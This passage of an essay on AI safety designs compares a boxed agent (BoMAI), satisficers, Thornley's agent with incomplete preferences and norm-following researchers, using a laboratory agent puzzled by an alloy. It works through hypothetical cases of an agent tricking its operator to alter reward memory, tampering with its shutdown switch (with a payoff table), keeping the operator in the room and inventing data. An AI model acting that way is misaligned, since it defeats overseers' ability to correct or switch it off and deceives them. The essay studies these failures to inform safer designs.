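The argument from the locked door has a gap. BoMAI might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory contains. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, this belief fits everything BoMAI has observed. BoMAI could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory.

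Cohen and colleagues therefore give less credence to hypotheses that need more memory to predict events within an episode. If each extra unit of memory halves the credence, 20 extra units cut it by a factor of about a million. They assume that modeling the outside world along with the room takes more memory than modeling the room alone. Given that assumption and a severe enough penalty, BoMAI will probably eventually stop seeking outside power. Their evidence for the assumption is that successful game-playing agents tend to use more memory in larger environments, but this is only loosely related. The result also doesn't cover how BoMAI behaves before it stops seeking outside power.

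A more immediate problem for an inquirer is that the operator rewards explanations that seem right. If contamination is easier to argue for than an unknown effect, BoMAI has an incentive to argue for contamination. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best case against its previous proposal, so that the operator gradually becomes a better judge.

BoMAI also has no incentive to run experiments that take longer than an episode. If the chemical analysis takes a week, the result will affect only rewards from later episodes, which BoMAI ignores. BoMAI will recommend the analysis only if the operator rewards recommendations that look informative. Someone could write a program that passed each result to a new episode and chose the next question, but then that program would be the open-ended inquirer.

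Limiting only the question or the budget is less effective. An agent that has to explain one alloy can keep checking its explanation forever, and a budget of $1,000 won't restrain an agent that can raise more money.

### Stopping at a good enough answer

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean choosing an option that meets an aspiration level instead of looking for the best one. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) presents a standard rule in which an agent explores until it finds an option above that level and then sticks with it.

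Suppose the laboratory's agent will accept any explanation to which it assigns a credence of at least 0.95. If swapping the sensor shows that the old one was faulty, the agent stops. If the old sensor was fine, the agent's credence in contamination rises from 0.3 to 0.75, which isn't enough, so it orders the analysis.

This agent doesn't rank outcomes above its level, so it doesn't prefer a credence of 0.99 to one of 0.95. It also differs from an agent that maximizes its chance of reaching 0.95, which would keep checking, like Tess with her date. But the rule doesn't restrict how the agent reaches its level. If the first plan it thinks of is to steal a better sensor, and the plan would work, the rule gives it no reason to look for another.

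The level is also hard to set. *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (2021) notes that if only the best option meets the level, the agent explores until it finds it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that exploration doesn't settle down when the level is too high, and studies agents that adjust the level as they learn. In open-ended inquiry, nobody knows in advance what is attainable. The agent may accept a poor explanation if the level falls after every failure, and it starts to resemble a maximizer if the level rises after every success, because it is never satisfied for long.

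*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) replaces the single level with a set of acceptable expected totals for several quantities, which the agent never combines into one score. The laboratory might ask for between 0.5 and 1 bit of information at a cost of no more than $500. If both tests are cheap enough, the agent can choose the safer one. The upper limit on information is useful because it rules out taking over the laboratory for a year to learn more. But setting that limit requires knowing roughly how much there is to find out, and a surprising result often suggests that nobody knows this.

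### No preference about how long to run

Elliott Thornley, who disputes that capable agents must have complete preferences, has proposed using gaps in an agent's preferences to make the agent easier to switch off. As Thorstad explains, Thornley first showed that under certain assumptions, agents will prevent their shutdown if they expect to do more good by staying on. Thornley's solution is an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length. It would rather learn 10 bits than 9 in ten hours, but it has no preference between any ten-hour history and any four-hour one.

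Suppose the laboratory's agent learns one bit per hour, and the staff are equally likely to switch it off after four hours or after ten. It can reduce the chance of the earlier shutdown to 10% by tampering with the switch for an hour, during which it learns nothing.

| Choice | Bits if it runs four hours | Bits if it runs ten hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 4 | 10 | 7 |
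| Tamper with it | 3 | 9 | 8.4 |

A maximizer will tamper with the switch. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each length and avoids any choice that is worse for some length and better for none. Tampering is worse for both lengths, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

The agent would, however, tamper with the switch if that helped its research. If the switch's wiring interfered with the sensor, removing the wiring might let the agent learn 5 bits in a four-hour history or 12 in a ten-hour one. Each is more than it would otherwise learn in that time, so the agent would remove the wiring. The rule can also make the agent careless. If a fire would end its history just as the switch does, the agent won't give up even one bit to put the fire out. The gaps in its preferences are only between histories of different lengths, so among ten-hour histories it still prefers those in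 which it has more furnaces, even if the furnaces belong to someone else.

### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems should meet the standards of a role instead of satisfying anyone's preferences. A general-purpose assistant would be held to the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that developers already do something like this, because people who rate a model's answers usually apply a standard such as harmlessness rather than report what they would want for themselves.

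An AI working as a laboratory researcher might have to check the equipment first, record every run, and ask before using up the only sample. Epoch AI's models broke a norm of this kind when they repeated training runs and kept the best result. Such norms needn't be assigned a value in bits of information. For example, a good researcher doesn't invent a reading, even if doing so would win a grant that paid for a thousand real ones.

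Some utility function fits this researcher's behavior, as it would anyone's, but that doesn't mean the researcher treats good conduct as a goal to promote. An AI that wanted to minimize fraud in science might invent one reading to trap a rival who would otherwise invent five, while an AI that follows a norm against inventing data doesn't invent any. The two would behave alike in most situations, so it might be hard to tell from training which one a developer had produced.

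Norms also reflect the circumstances in which people developed them. Recording every run is a good rule for a person who does three a day, but an AI that does a million overnight could follow it and leave its colleagues unable to find anything. Someone has to revise the rule, and doing that well requires knowing its purpose. If the AI revises it and judges each new version by how much it helps people understand, the AI is again pursuing understanding as a goal.

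### When none of the explanations fits

Suppose the two tests show that the sensor works and the sample is pure. The only explanation left is the effect that nobody has described. It is evening, and the staff want to switch everything off.

| Design | What it does about the alloy | What it does about the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Information maximizer | Looks for new theories and more equipment | Resists if it expects to learn more by staying on |
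| Scientist AI | Suggests theories and tests if someone asks | Nothing |
| Boxed agent | Gives the most convincing explanation it can | Tries to keep the operator in the room until time runs out, since leaving early loses reward |
| Satisficer | Stops if "an unknown effect" counts as an explanation, and otherwise keeps looking | May resist if it isn't satisfied yet |
| Agent with incomplete preferences | Looks for new theories and more equipment | Won't give up any information to stay on |
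| Norm-following researcher | Reports the result and the failed explanations | Complies if its role requires it |

The satisficer's stopping rule doesn't specify whether "something we haven't thought of" counts as an answer. The agent's credence in an unknown effect is now 1, but that explains nothing. If the laboratory requires an actual mechanism, the agent may have to search for years.

Developers could combine these designs. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one part of a system that also includes independent checks and operational controls. In the laboratory, an agent with incomplete preferences could propose experiments, the Scientist AI could estimate their risks, and the staff could decide which to run. The estimates would be the weak point, because Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognize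 the relevant hazards. An alloy that behaves in a way nobody has described may well pose a hazard that the data don't reveal.
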